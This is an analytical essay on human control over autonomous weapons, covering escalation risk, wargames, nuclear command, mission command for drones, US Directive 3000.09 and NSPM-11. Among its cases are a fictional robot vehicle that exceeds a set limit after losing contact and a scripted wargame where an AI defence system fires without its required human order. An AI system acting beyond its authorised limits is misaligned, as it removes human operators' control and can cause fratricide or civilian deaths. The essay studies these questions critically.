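In another respect, war carries less risk of runaway escalation than share trading, because drones have to cross the space between them, while trading programs can react to one another in milliseconds. At 100 km/h, a drone needs 12 minutes to reach a swarm 20 kilometres away, though only 36 seconds to reach one a kilometre away. Asked about cyberspace at his Carnegie Council talk, Scharre said that a physical flash war was "probably not that plausible", because people could begin to react at the speeds involved. He worried more about cyber weapons, which have no distance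 to cross.

That is a large concession, but Altmann and Sauer's scenario assumes that the swarms are already close together, so both views can be right. If two navies keep their swarms 20 kilometres apart, their officers have time to intervene, at least until one side fires a weapon that is much faster than a drone. Preset limits on where swarms can operate can therefore serve partly as a circuit breaker, and each side can set its own limits.

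A fight between two swarms also becomes a war only if somebody sends in other forces, or if the software has authority to call on them or to attack crewed ships. Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanism wouldn't operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons. It requires two forces that have delegated the decision to fire, are within reach of each other, and can hit something their governments would go to war over.

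### Threats that nobody can call back

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of the Cold War thinking on deterrence, argued that a threat can become more believable when the person making it gives up the option to back down. The usual illustration is a game of chicken in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window, so the other has to swerve.

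Keating describes a 2019 paper in which Michael Horowitz applied this idea to the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy had ordered the US Navy to blockade Cuba. With modern technology, he could have programmed weapons to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to run the blockade, without waiting for his order. Soviet leaders who doubted his nerve would then have had less reason to test it.

Such a threat is worthwhile only if the weapons almost never fire. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival will challenge the blockade if it thinks the president may back down, and that backing down means a loss of 10. The expected loss is 2. An automatic response reduces the chance of a challenge to 1 per cent, but any challenge now leads to a war with a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 1. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that the weapons start the same war by firing at a ship that wasn't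 challenging the blockade, the expected loss rises to 3, and the president would have done better without the automatic threat.

For the weapons to deter a rival, the rival also has to know about them, understand what sets them off, and be able to hold back its own forces. This last condition failed during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, under American depth charges, nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. He was out of contact with Moscow, so a threat against Moscow could not have influenced him.

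It is also hard for a state to prove that its operators have given up control. Altmann and Sauer note that the difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may be a single checkbox in the software, which the owner could change back within minutes. A rival may therefore suspect that the operators still have control. Giving up control would then make the threat no more credible, but would still carry the risk of an accident.

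Schelling's logic has some experimental support. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports three studies of nuclear threats, each of which found at least some evidence that automated threats are more credible or effective than threats that people would carry out. The evidence was inconsistent across the studies, and a more credible threat isn't necessarily worth making. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that leaders generally want to avoid tying their hands so that they can control escalation. He seems right that this will limit the appeal of irrevocable weapons, though a weak leader facing a stronger rival may still find them appealing.

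### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. The United States answered with a cyberattack, and President Trump said a pilot on board would have made "a big, big difference".

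Lin-Greenberg offers two explanations. Leaders who lose only a machine see less need to destroy the weapons that shot it down, and they are less angry. The cases fit both explanations, but they also differ in other ways. For example, Russia may have been losing patience by the time of Turkey's second shootdown.

To isolate the effect of the crew, he ran seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, each acting as a US military planning cell. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

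| | Predator drone (4 teams) | Crewed MC-12 (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery mission | 1, and only if it was easy | 2 |
| Typical response | Diplomatic protest, moved or escorted flights, a show of force | Strikes on air defences or other military targets |

Players who lost the drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on a team that had lost the crewed aircraft said, "The gloves are off." Even so, the teams that chose strikes tried to limit them. One picked aircraft hangars to avoid killing people, and another planned to attack only forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

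The result is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven teams. If three teams would have chosen strikes whichever type of aircraft they lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario, and they too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone. This held even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft survived, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

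The games had only one side, so they can't show how Katunia would have replied or whether the crisis would have kept escalating. The players also had no voters to think about, unlike politicians. Lin-Greenberg expects the restraint to weaken if an enemy keeps shooting drones down. In another wargame, he found that players who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot at drones. His later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), concludes that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate.

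Because the Predator has a remote pilot, these results concern the absence of a crew, not of human control. A government can keep an operator in charge of what the machine attacks and still react more mildly to losing it than to losing a crewed aircraft. Nothing in the games suggests that an enemy would be as calm about the deaths of its own people just because a machine had chosen them.

### Wargames with autonomous weapons

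RAND's 2020 game did include weapons that act by themselves. It was set in a future in which the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against a regionally dominant China, and all four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Players signalled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were, much as Schelling's logic would suggest. But the speed of the systems also led to unintended escalation.

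In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who worked on the game, says the designers had wondered whether robots might simply destroy each other without anyone much caring. The fighting then killed people, and, in her words, "It was a different game after that." This agrees with Lin-Greenberg's result, but governments should take only limited comfort from that result, since a fight that begins between machines may go on to kill people.

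RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This probably follows from Lin-Greenberg's finding. An enemy who expects retaliation for killing a crew has more reason to leave a crewed ship alone, so a navy that replaces the ship with a drone may make incidents less serious but more frequent. However, RAND found that allies may not see the replacement as a weaker security commitment.

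A more recent game gave players a direct choice about human control. Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran it in autumn 2025 with congressional-style policy staff and China specialists in Washington, and Keating took part. His group played senior Chinese military leaders advising President Xi Jinping during a confrontation over Taiwan. Chinese commanders wanted to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area and fire at threats. The system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

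Keating's group turned the system on but required a human order before it fired. According to Keating, every group kept a human in the loop, even when told that the system was reliable and no matter how dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing Americans and bringing the two countries close to war.

The malfunction was scripted, so the game can't show how likely one is. It also can't show whether human approval made the crisis better or worse, because no group chose to do without it. It does suggest that experienced people want to keep control when they are offered a fast alternative, though these were Americans imagining what Chinese leaders would do. The game also illustrates a practical weakness of approval designs. If the rule requiring an order is software, the fault that makes the weapon fire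 may also bypass the rule.

Who makes the decisions can matter as much as who controls the weapon. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan Strait game in which the same Chinese team, again played by Americans, faced two American security councils, one made up of people and one simulated by AI. The team backed down against the people, who seemed readier to fight, but attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups when facing the AI, which had signalled a preference for avoiding confrontation. The result has more to do with the AI's signals than with its being a machine, and a tougher AI might have deterred the attacks.

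Researchers have also let language models play the leaders on both sides. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that models behaved quite differently from one another in simulated nuclear crises. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected escalation because of earlier studies, but in their first game two nuclear-armed AI players avoided war. Neither result provides much evidence about operator control, because these games replace the leaders without changing the leaders' control over weapons.

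A wargame can reveal a possibility that planners hadn't considered. Wong quotes Schelling's remark that even intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them. But a wargame can't give the probability of a war, because the players face no real danger and the designers decide how the imaginary weapons behave. Repeated games can compare two conditions, as Lin-Greenberg's did, but none of these games tested operator control that way. Such a test would put many pairs of opposing teams through the same crisis, randomly giving some of them weapons they could recall and others weapons they couldn't.

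### Nuclear weapons: always and never

Nuclear forces must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after an attack has killed commanders and cut communications, and must never be used without such an order. Meeting both requirements is known as the always/never problem. It is difficult because precautions against one failure tend to make the other more likely. For example, requiring an extra approval makes an unauthorised launch harder, but adds a step at which a valid order can fail.

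In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors it was a malfunction, and he was right. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 31 per cent. If a watch officer catches 99 out of every 100, the chance that at least one gets past the officer is only about 0.4 per cent. But an officer who is inclined to doubt warnings may also dismiss a real attack.

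Machine learning could make warnings faster and give leaders more time to think. But Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train the software on simulated data, since there are almost no real nuclear attacks to learn from. Someone in Petrov's position might also trust the software too much to question it.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guard against the opposite danger, that an attack would leave nobody able to order retaliation. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If it got no response, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

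On this description, Perimeter could have caused an accidental war only if it made a false detection and also lost contact with headquarters. Requiring both is much safer than acting on the detection alone if the two failures are independent, but a large accident or a conventional attack on Moscow might have caused both. Perimeter could also have helped Soviet leaders to wait, because if they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

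Horowitz mainly argues that a country's choice depends on its confidence in its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country with missile submarines that an enemy can't find doesn't need to respond within minutes, so it can leave the decision to people. A country that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first attack has a much stronger reason to automate. Lin (2025) similarly argues that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command apart from a country's forces and doctrine, and thinks AI could even strengthen human control in some settings.

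AI might also weaken that confidence by helping an enemy track submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts this will be easy. A launcher can move while the attacker is still passing its position to a missile crew, and watching the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors with better batteries than exist now. But a government only has to believe its weapons are vulnerable to start looking for a faster way to use them.

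An uncrewed submarine or bomber carrying nuclear weapons could stay on patrol far longer than a crewed one, which might help a small nuclear force survive. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, though its progress is disputed. The US Air Force took the opposite approach with its B-21 bomber. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who was in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew on board, particularly for the nuclear mission. A crew can question an order that makes no sense and can still turn back if the radio fails.

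## Command by intent or by direct control

A bomber crew that loses its radio can still act sensibly because it knows its mission's purpose. Armies have built a method of command on this principle, and several writers now want to extend it to autonomous weapons. A commander would give a group of drones a goal and limits instead of steering each drone or approving each strike.

### Why armies adopted mission command

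Mission command grew out of Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena, according to the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019). Prussian reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would react faster if they could decide for themselves. The Germans called the resulting method *Auftragstaktik* and wrote it into their drill regulations in 1888. A commander gave a subordinate a goal, resources and a time frame, and the subordinate worked out the plan. Subordinates had to respond to what they saw, even against earlier instructions.

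The US Army's 1905 regulations applied the same idea to slow communications. If the situation might change before an order arrived, its author was to avoid detailed instructions, stress the goal and "leave open the means to be employed".

The US Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) gives an example of the delay that can result when a distant official keeps the decision to attack. On 12 March 1994, Bosnian Serb artillery fired on French UN troops near Bihac. Two NATO A-10s arrived within minutes of the request for help, but the UN Secretary-General's special representative had to authorise any attack, and he first spent several hours seeking a political solution. Approval came at midnight on the 13th. Bad weather, communications problems and trouble finding the targets again then caused more delay, and the mission ended without an air strike. The Air Force blames "undue retention of authority".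 The official may have had good reasons for caution, since a strike could have drawn the UN further into the war, but the delay left the French troops without the help they had requested.

### Can a machine fill the subordinate's place?

A lieutenant who is out of contact with headquarters has to understand the purpose of an order, notice when it no longer fits the situation, and answer for the result.

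Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, think a soldier could explain a mission's purpose to a swarm, but only if the software has the same reference points as the soldier. Officers acquire theirs through map exercises, war games and common training, so a short order can leave a lot unsaid. An officer told to "hold the bridge" knows that the bridge should still be standing afterwards. A good language model would probably interpret the order the same way, but it is less likely to predict correctly what this particular commander would sacrifice to keep the bridge. Interpreting the order correctly is also no help until the model can recognise what is happening at the bridge from a drone's camera.

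The US Air Force expects its people to use their initiative when "existing orders no longer fit the situation". Software can easily check conditions that somebody has listed, such as a fuel level or a boundary, but it is much harder for software to notice that something unlisted matters.

A machine can't be held responsible for its actions. Robert Bunker, whose 2020 paper is the subject of an article from the Association of the US Army (AUSA), wrote that machines do not understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Responsibility therefore falls on whoever wrote or signed the order. The Air Force warns that commanders who are held responsible for things they can't control tend to protect themselves by withholding authority. A commander who expects to be blamed for every mistake a swarm makes may give it very narrow orders or not launch it.

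### The case for not waiting

David Petraeus, a retired US general, and Isaac Flanagan argue for extensive delegation to autonomous systems in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, predicting that the side that waits for human approval will lose. They expect these systems to fight in formations as large as a battalion, with air, ground and sea machines coordinating among themselves from launch. Such a formation wouldn't have to wait while staff prepare options, a commander chooses one and subordinates pass the order to pilots. It could also keep attacking when jamming cuts its links.

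The commander would do most of the work before the battle by setting the area, time limits, targets, prohibited actions and conditions for aborting. The machines might be allowed to attack armoured vehicles moving along a corridor, but need a person's approval before engaging anything within 500 metres of a hospital or school. People would monitor the mission and could redirect or abort it whenever communications allowed.

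Petraeus and Flanagan would also have people decide when to escalate and whether a strike serves the political aim. This is hard to reconcile with their prediction about waiting. A person who approves "bridges" as targets in advance will miss a case like the Raqqa water pipeline, but checking each bridge slows the formation down.

Petraeus and Flanagan's main example from combat involved direct control. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in what was reportedly the first offensive operation using only uncrewed systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defences, with drones overhead, and infantry later took the ground. Pilots in separate places watched shared video and coordinated the machines by hand. No machines were lost to jamming, which Petraeus and Flanagan credit to careful planning and disciplined communications. Faster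 enemies or heavier jamming may yet prove them right, but this battle shows that an army can win without giving up human approval.

They concede that software subordinates need much more rigorous advance planning than human ones. This reverses the 1905 rule that an officer who may lose contact should get a shorter order, because a machine in the same position needs a longer one. Mission command for machines is therefore closer than its name suggests to the detailed planning that mission command replaced.

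In March 2026 the two men wrote that the United States had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations. In May they warned that spending $54.6 billion on autonomous warfare without doctrine could lead to waste, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026). This warning holds even if their prediction about human approval is wrong, because remotely controlled formations need doctrine too.

### Control written down in advance

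In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Before an operation, a commander works through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. The simulation slows down fast systems, such as automatic cyber defences, and speeds up slow ones, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, so that people can follow each decision at a comfortable pace. The directive describes the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions it suits, the missions it may perform, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what.

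Devitt also points out a serious weakness in her model. Plenty of evidence shows that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation can cover every combination of events. War is at least as hard to foresee. She answers that designers can limit a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine can't revise or depart from its authorised actions. This makes it more predictable than a lieutenant, but less useful when the plan fails. Devitt herself cites the Battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

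Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Meaningful Human Command*, would give the machine more freedom. They argue that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous systems and gives the enemy a link to attack, so people should command machines much as they command subordinates. Bunker had judged that machines could accept risk, could not take part in mutual trust, and could only partly manage shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues argue that machines can manage all of these last four, though they limit initiative to set bounds.

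They base this largely on a fictional story. A robot vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Dust on the track makes it slow down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about this partway through and approves.

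The commander never said what to do if nobody answered, so the software exceeded a limit, as most drivers would have. That is harmless when the limit concerns a few minutes of driving, but it could be disastrous when the limit marks the edge of a strike area with friendly troops on the other side. Unless its directive covered the case, Devitt's machine would have stopped at the tree, and the soldier might have died.

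A commander could decide separately for each limit whether the machine may exceed it. The machine might be free to exceed limits on travel time, fuel or its own losses if the purpose requires it, but never limits on area, type of target or finishing time. The story can't show whether a real machine would apply this distinction sensibly, because its writers decided what the vehicle understood.

### When approval comes too late

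In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University give a different reason for criticising systems that rely on an operator to approve strikes. By the time the operator is asked, the software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Suppose a swarm moves north at 5.40 and its operator is asked at 6.00 to approve a strike on a tank there. The operator can refuse, but it may be too late to send the swarm south, where the commander needed it. Requiring approval for every earlier step would avoid this, but the software would lose the speed that makes it attractive.

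They would instead build the commander's preferences into the software that makes the earlier choices. Their model treats a system's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast changes, much as a sound is a mixture of low and high notes. Slow changes concern lasting things such as the commander's intent, and fast ones are reactions to local events. *A*(*f*) is the strength of the behaviour at each frequency *f*, and *W*(*f*) is a weight that strengthens or weakens it. The resulting behaviour, *S*(*f*), is presumably their product:

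*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*)

In a tense crisis, a commander might set a low weight for fast reactions. But frequency measures only how quickly behaviour changes, so the weight can't distinguish a correct fast reaction, such as dodging a missile, from a mistaken one, such as switching to a wrong target. A weapon also has to either fire or not, so somebody still has to turn the weights into a rule for when to fire. The article reports no test of the model.

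The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. At Minab, for example, the error was in the target file long before launch. But late approval can still help, as when the F-15E crew over Serbia recognised a church seconds before impact. In *Losing the Loop*, published a month before the other article, Annett and Giordano (2026) themselves call for mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds. Together, the two articles support involving people earlier and keeping approval for the decisions that could widen a war.

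### Control from too high up

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, divide a military decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They expect machines to speed up everything except deciding, which needs judgement and experience and should stay with people. They worry that the wrong people will end up deciding, because a general who sees the same picture as a squad leader may be tempted to run the squad. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often had to approve targets for operations by squads and platoons. They also fear that political leaders will treat AI as an oracle and stop listening to experienced staff.

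They compare the German 7th Panzer Division in France in 1940 with the US 1st Marine Division in Iraq in 2003. The German commander had freedom partly because the technology of the time didn't allow close supervision. The whole American chain of command could watch the Marines advance, so their commander had only as much freedom as his superiors allowed.

This comparison shows that the temptation exists, but not that it did harm. The US Army cites the "thunder runs" into Baghdad, during the same invasion, as an example of successful mission command. Senior commanders stated a clear intent and trusted their subordinates to carry it out. Good communications therefore don't prevent delegation, though superiors need the discipline to watch without interfering.

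When a weapon needs approval to strike, a request that can reach a company commander can usually be forwarded to a general as well. Each step up adds delay, so the order should name the lowest-ranking person who can approve a strike. Adam Ropelewski warns in the Modern War Institute's *The Modern War Journal* (2026) that relying too much on software's recommendations could also weaken junior officers' initiative.

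### An order to twelve drones

Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer, suggested in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute that commanders give machines the most concrete part of their intent, the key tasks. In his fictional example, scout drones that have lost contact with their operators search a series of areas for targets on a list. A drone that finds one flies back towards its operator until it can report the position. People still decide whether to strike, but if the flight back takes ten minutes, a truck travelling at 60 km/h will have moved ten kilometres.

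An armed group could attack at once. Suppose a brigade is about to cross a bridge from west to east, and its commander gives 12 attack drones this order:

| Part of the order | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the bridge open for the brigade |
| Area | A strip along the road east of the bridge, 6 km long and 1 km wide |
| Time | 5.00 to 6.30 |
| Permitted targets | Tanks and armoured carriers driving west, towards the bridge |
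| Prohibited targets | Anything within 500 metres of the village clinic |
| Loss limits | Use no more than eight drones; return if the first four strikes leave no wreck |
| Conditions for stopping | A recall order, six armoured vehicles destroyed, or more than ten civilian vehicles on the road |
| If the link fails | Continue within the same limits |

The link fails at 5.20. Each row below is a separate way in which the situation might then change:

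| Change | What the drones do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees fill the road | Stop attacking | The limit works |
| The enemy tows inflatable tanks towards the bridge | Hit four, then return | Four drones wasted instead of eight |
| Enemy tanks take a farm track 800 metres north of the road | Nothing, because the track is outside the area | The tanks reach the bridge |
| Enemy engineers arrive in ordinary trucks and lay charges under the bridge | Nothing, because trucks are not permitted targets | The brigade may lose the bridge |
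| A friendly armoured carrier turns back west with wounded soldiers | Attack it | Fratricide |
| Enemy crews drive west under white flags | Attack them | Other crews are less likely to surrender |
| The brigade cancels the crossing at 5.30 | Keep attacking for up to an hour | Drones wasted on a purpose that no longer exists |

Preset limits work when somebody has foreseen the problem and the drones can measure it, but they fail when a measurable sign stops matching what the commander cares about. For example, driving west was a reasonable sign that a vehicle belonged to the enemy until a friendly carrier turned round and headed west too.

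A human platoon cut off in the same place would probably notice the engineers, the tanks on the farm track and the white flags. It might recognise the friendly carrier, although people at Nasiriyah failed to do so in a similar situation. But like the drones, it would not know that the brigade had cancelled the crossing. Understanding the commander's intent helps subordinates respond to changes they can see, but they need communication to learn of changes elsewhere, so better software can't fully replace live control.

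The commander could broaden the order to cover anything that threatens the bridge. The drones might then stop the engineers, but they might also attack villagers sheltering underneath.

A simpler improvement is to make the order expire a set time after the last contact. Suppose a change that spoils the order occurs on average once every two hours and is equally likely at any minute. The chance that the order is still sound after *t* minutes without contact is e^(−*t*/120). Suppose nine in ten targets are valid under a sound order, but only half are under a spoiled one. If a wrong strike does five times as much harm as a right one does good, as in the earlier drone example, unsupervised strikes are worthwhile only while at least five in six targets are valid. The expected share of valid targets falls below that level about 22 minutes after the last contact.

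By this calculation, the drones should stop at 5.42. They would then avoid hitting a friendly carrier at 6.00, but would leave the bridge unguarded for the last 48 minutes. If spoiling changes came only once every ten hours, as they might on a quiet stretch of sea, the drones could continue for about an hour and 50 minutes after losing contact. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same order can safely last much longer in one place than in another.

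### What exercises have tested

Published exercises provide little direct evidence about which form of command works best. MilitarySpot describes a planning exercise in which US Army researchers took two experienced non-commissioned officers through four reconnaissance scenarios that might benefit from robots. The exercise was meant to help design the robot teams and did not compare forms of command. In a survey by Lushenko and Sparrow, which Hepworth and colleagues cite, US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people direct machines than in teams where machines direct people, but this preference does not show how well either kind of team fights.

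The field exercises with 100 robots come closer to command by intent, but they don't show whether the group would have done better under more direct control. The experiments on approval and veto designs compared forms of control but did not test whether a machine could still do useful work after losing contact.

A fair trial would give several crews the same drones and missions, and randomly assign each crew to pilot the drones, approve their strikes or write their orders in advance. The organisers would cut the links without warning and change the situation, sometimes in ways the drones could detect and sometimes in ways only headquarters would know about. They would count valid targets hit, valid targets missed and wrong targets hit. Scoring the two kinds of change separately would show how much of the lost performance better software could recover and how much would require a working link.

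## How much control governments require

A government decides whether to buy a weapon, who must approve it and which modes its crew may use before a commander writes any order for it. The United States has published unusually detailed rules on these decisions. In 2026 the White House, Congress and a leading AI company disagreed about how those rules should change.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

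The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service explains the word is meant to be flexible because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

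Human judgment in this sense covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who sends a munition to hunt radars in one valley for an hour could satisfy the rule without seeing any of the radars, as long as he understands the weapon and has good reason to think the radars there belong to the enemy. A rule requiring someone to approve every strike would have excluded automatic missile defence and any weapon that chooses its targets beyond radio range.

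The directive therefore concentrates on what happens before launch. Tests must show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. The armed services must certify that operators are trained. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system performs itself. Confusion about this contributed to the loss of the Navy F-18 in 2003.

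The directive also allows for some unintended engagements. It calls for keeping them at "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". The strike model involves the same trade-off, since a good strike that never happens counts as a loss. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable, so the officials who approve each weapon have to decide.

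The main military judgment behind these requirements is that a weapon can operate with less human control if tests show that it behaves predictably. Scharre's doubts about testing apply here, since an enemy may find a weakness that the testers missed.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Most weapons that select their own targets need high-level approval twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries (for policy, and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Quick reprogramming is especially valuable when thousands of drones share one flaw,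 though it cannot fix those already out of contact.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review:

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile aimed at a chosen tank | No | An operator selected the target |
| Drone with terminal guidance, locked on by its pilot | No | An operator selected the target |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while the crew supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects in a fast or very large attack |
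| The same gun set to fire automatically at people | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment as a target |
| Automatic jammer that disrupts enemy radars | No | It uses no lethal or physical force |
| Loitering munition that attacks any tank in an area | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| Drone with one mode that needs approval and another that doesn't | Yes | The autonomous mode counts even if crews seldom use it |

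Weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt from senior review because the crew may have no time to approve each shot. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. An uncrewed vessel could shoot down an incoming drone with a weapon that had not gone through the review, provided that an operator supervised. A weapon designed to fire on sailors trying to seize the vessel, as Chinese sailors seized the American underwater drone, would need the review.

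Commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exempt categories, so they can't avoid the review by changing its mode in the field. An approved weapon can also need a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This guards against trusting software in one theatre when it was trained in another. It could also slow an army whose enemy changes its jamming or camouflage every few weeks.

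The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's requirements for human judgment and testing, so on paper even a weapon rushed into a war has to meet them.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is in practice. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through it. The department must send Congress a yearly report on approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. A provision of the 2026 defense act, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, also requires the defense secretary to notify Congress of waivers.

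Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and much of it sets out how to approve weapons that work without a human operator in the loop. The statement might describe usual American practice, but Patriot batteries in automatic mode have long been an exception. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, though they have said the country may be compelled to if its competitors do.

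### The order to update it

NSPM-11, the national security memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The White House wants the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and it requires all AI used for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

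The controllability requirement could be very demanding, because nobody can monitor or correct a munition that has lost its link. If the Pentagon reads the requirement strictly, it would have to give up some of the weapons most useful under heavy jamming. But if preset limits count as corrective action, the requirement adds little to the 2023 directive. An updated directive would need to specify whether they count.

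The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public statement of the policy. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress may hear of an update before the public does. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues within the same 90 days, and the annex might cover cases that the public directive leaves open.

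The memorandum raises the concern that rivals will delegate to machines first. It accuses them of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and blames earlier administrations for slowing American adoption. It is also concerned with discipline, treating an unbroken chain of command as the source of public trust in the armed forces and holding commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. These concerns conflict when a weapon must act too quickly for anyone in the chain of command to intervene.

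Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might cause such incidents on purpose. If an enemy tricked an American drone into attacking a village near a US base in an allied country, the host government might close the base or its airspace to American forces. Losing that access could harm them far more than losing the drone.

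This is a good military reason for caution, because one accident could affect every unit that relies on the base. The letter gives no evidence that any adversary has planned such an operation. It asks whether the Pentagon has assessed the possibility, and whether the United States has briefed its allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that don't attack them, but in the accidents Ding studied, the people who designed and bought the software didn't have to fight with it, so that interest didn't always shape the product.

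Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that new technology could make any policy outdated in six months, and that the rules have to take account of what adversaries are doing. His argument supports the annual review, but it could also be used to justify loosening the rules every year, since there will nearly always be a report of a rival's faster weapon.

### Control over the supplier

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An operator's ability to stop his drones is a different kind of control, and it does not prevent their manufacturer from stopping them too.

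A supplier that shuts down targeting software during a battle affects a commander much as an enemy jammer would. Even a well-meant update could cause trouble if it recognised vehicles better on average but handled one type differently, because crews might have spent months learning how the old version behaved. The supplier still needs some way to repair faults, so government approval of changes matters more than a complete ban.

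The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, including declaring it a supply-chain risk.

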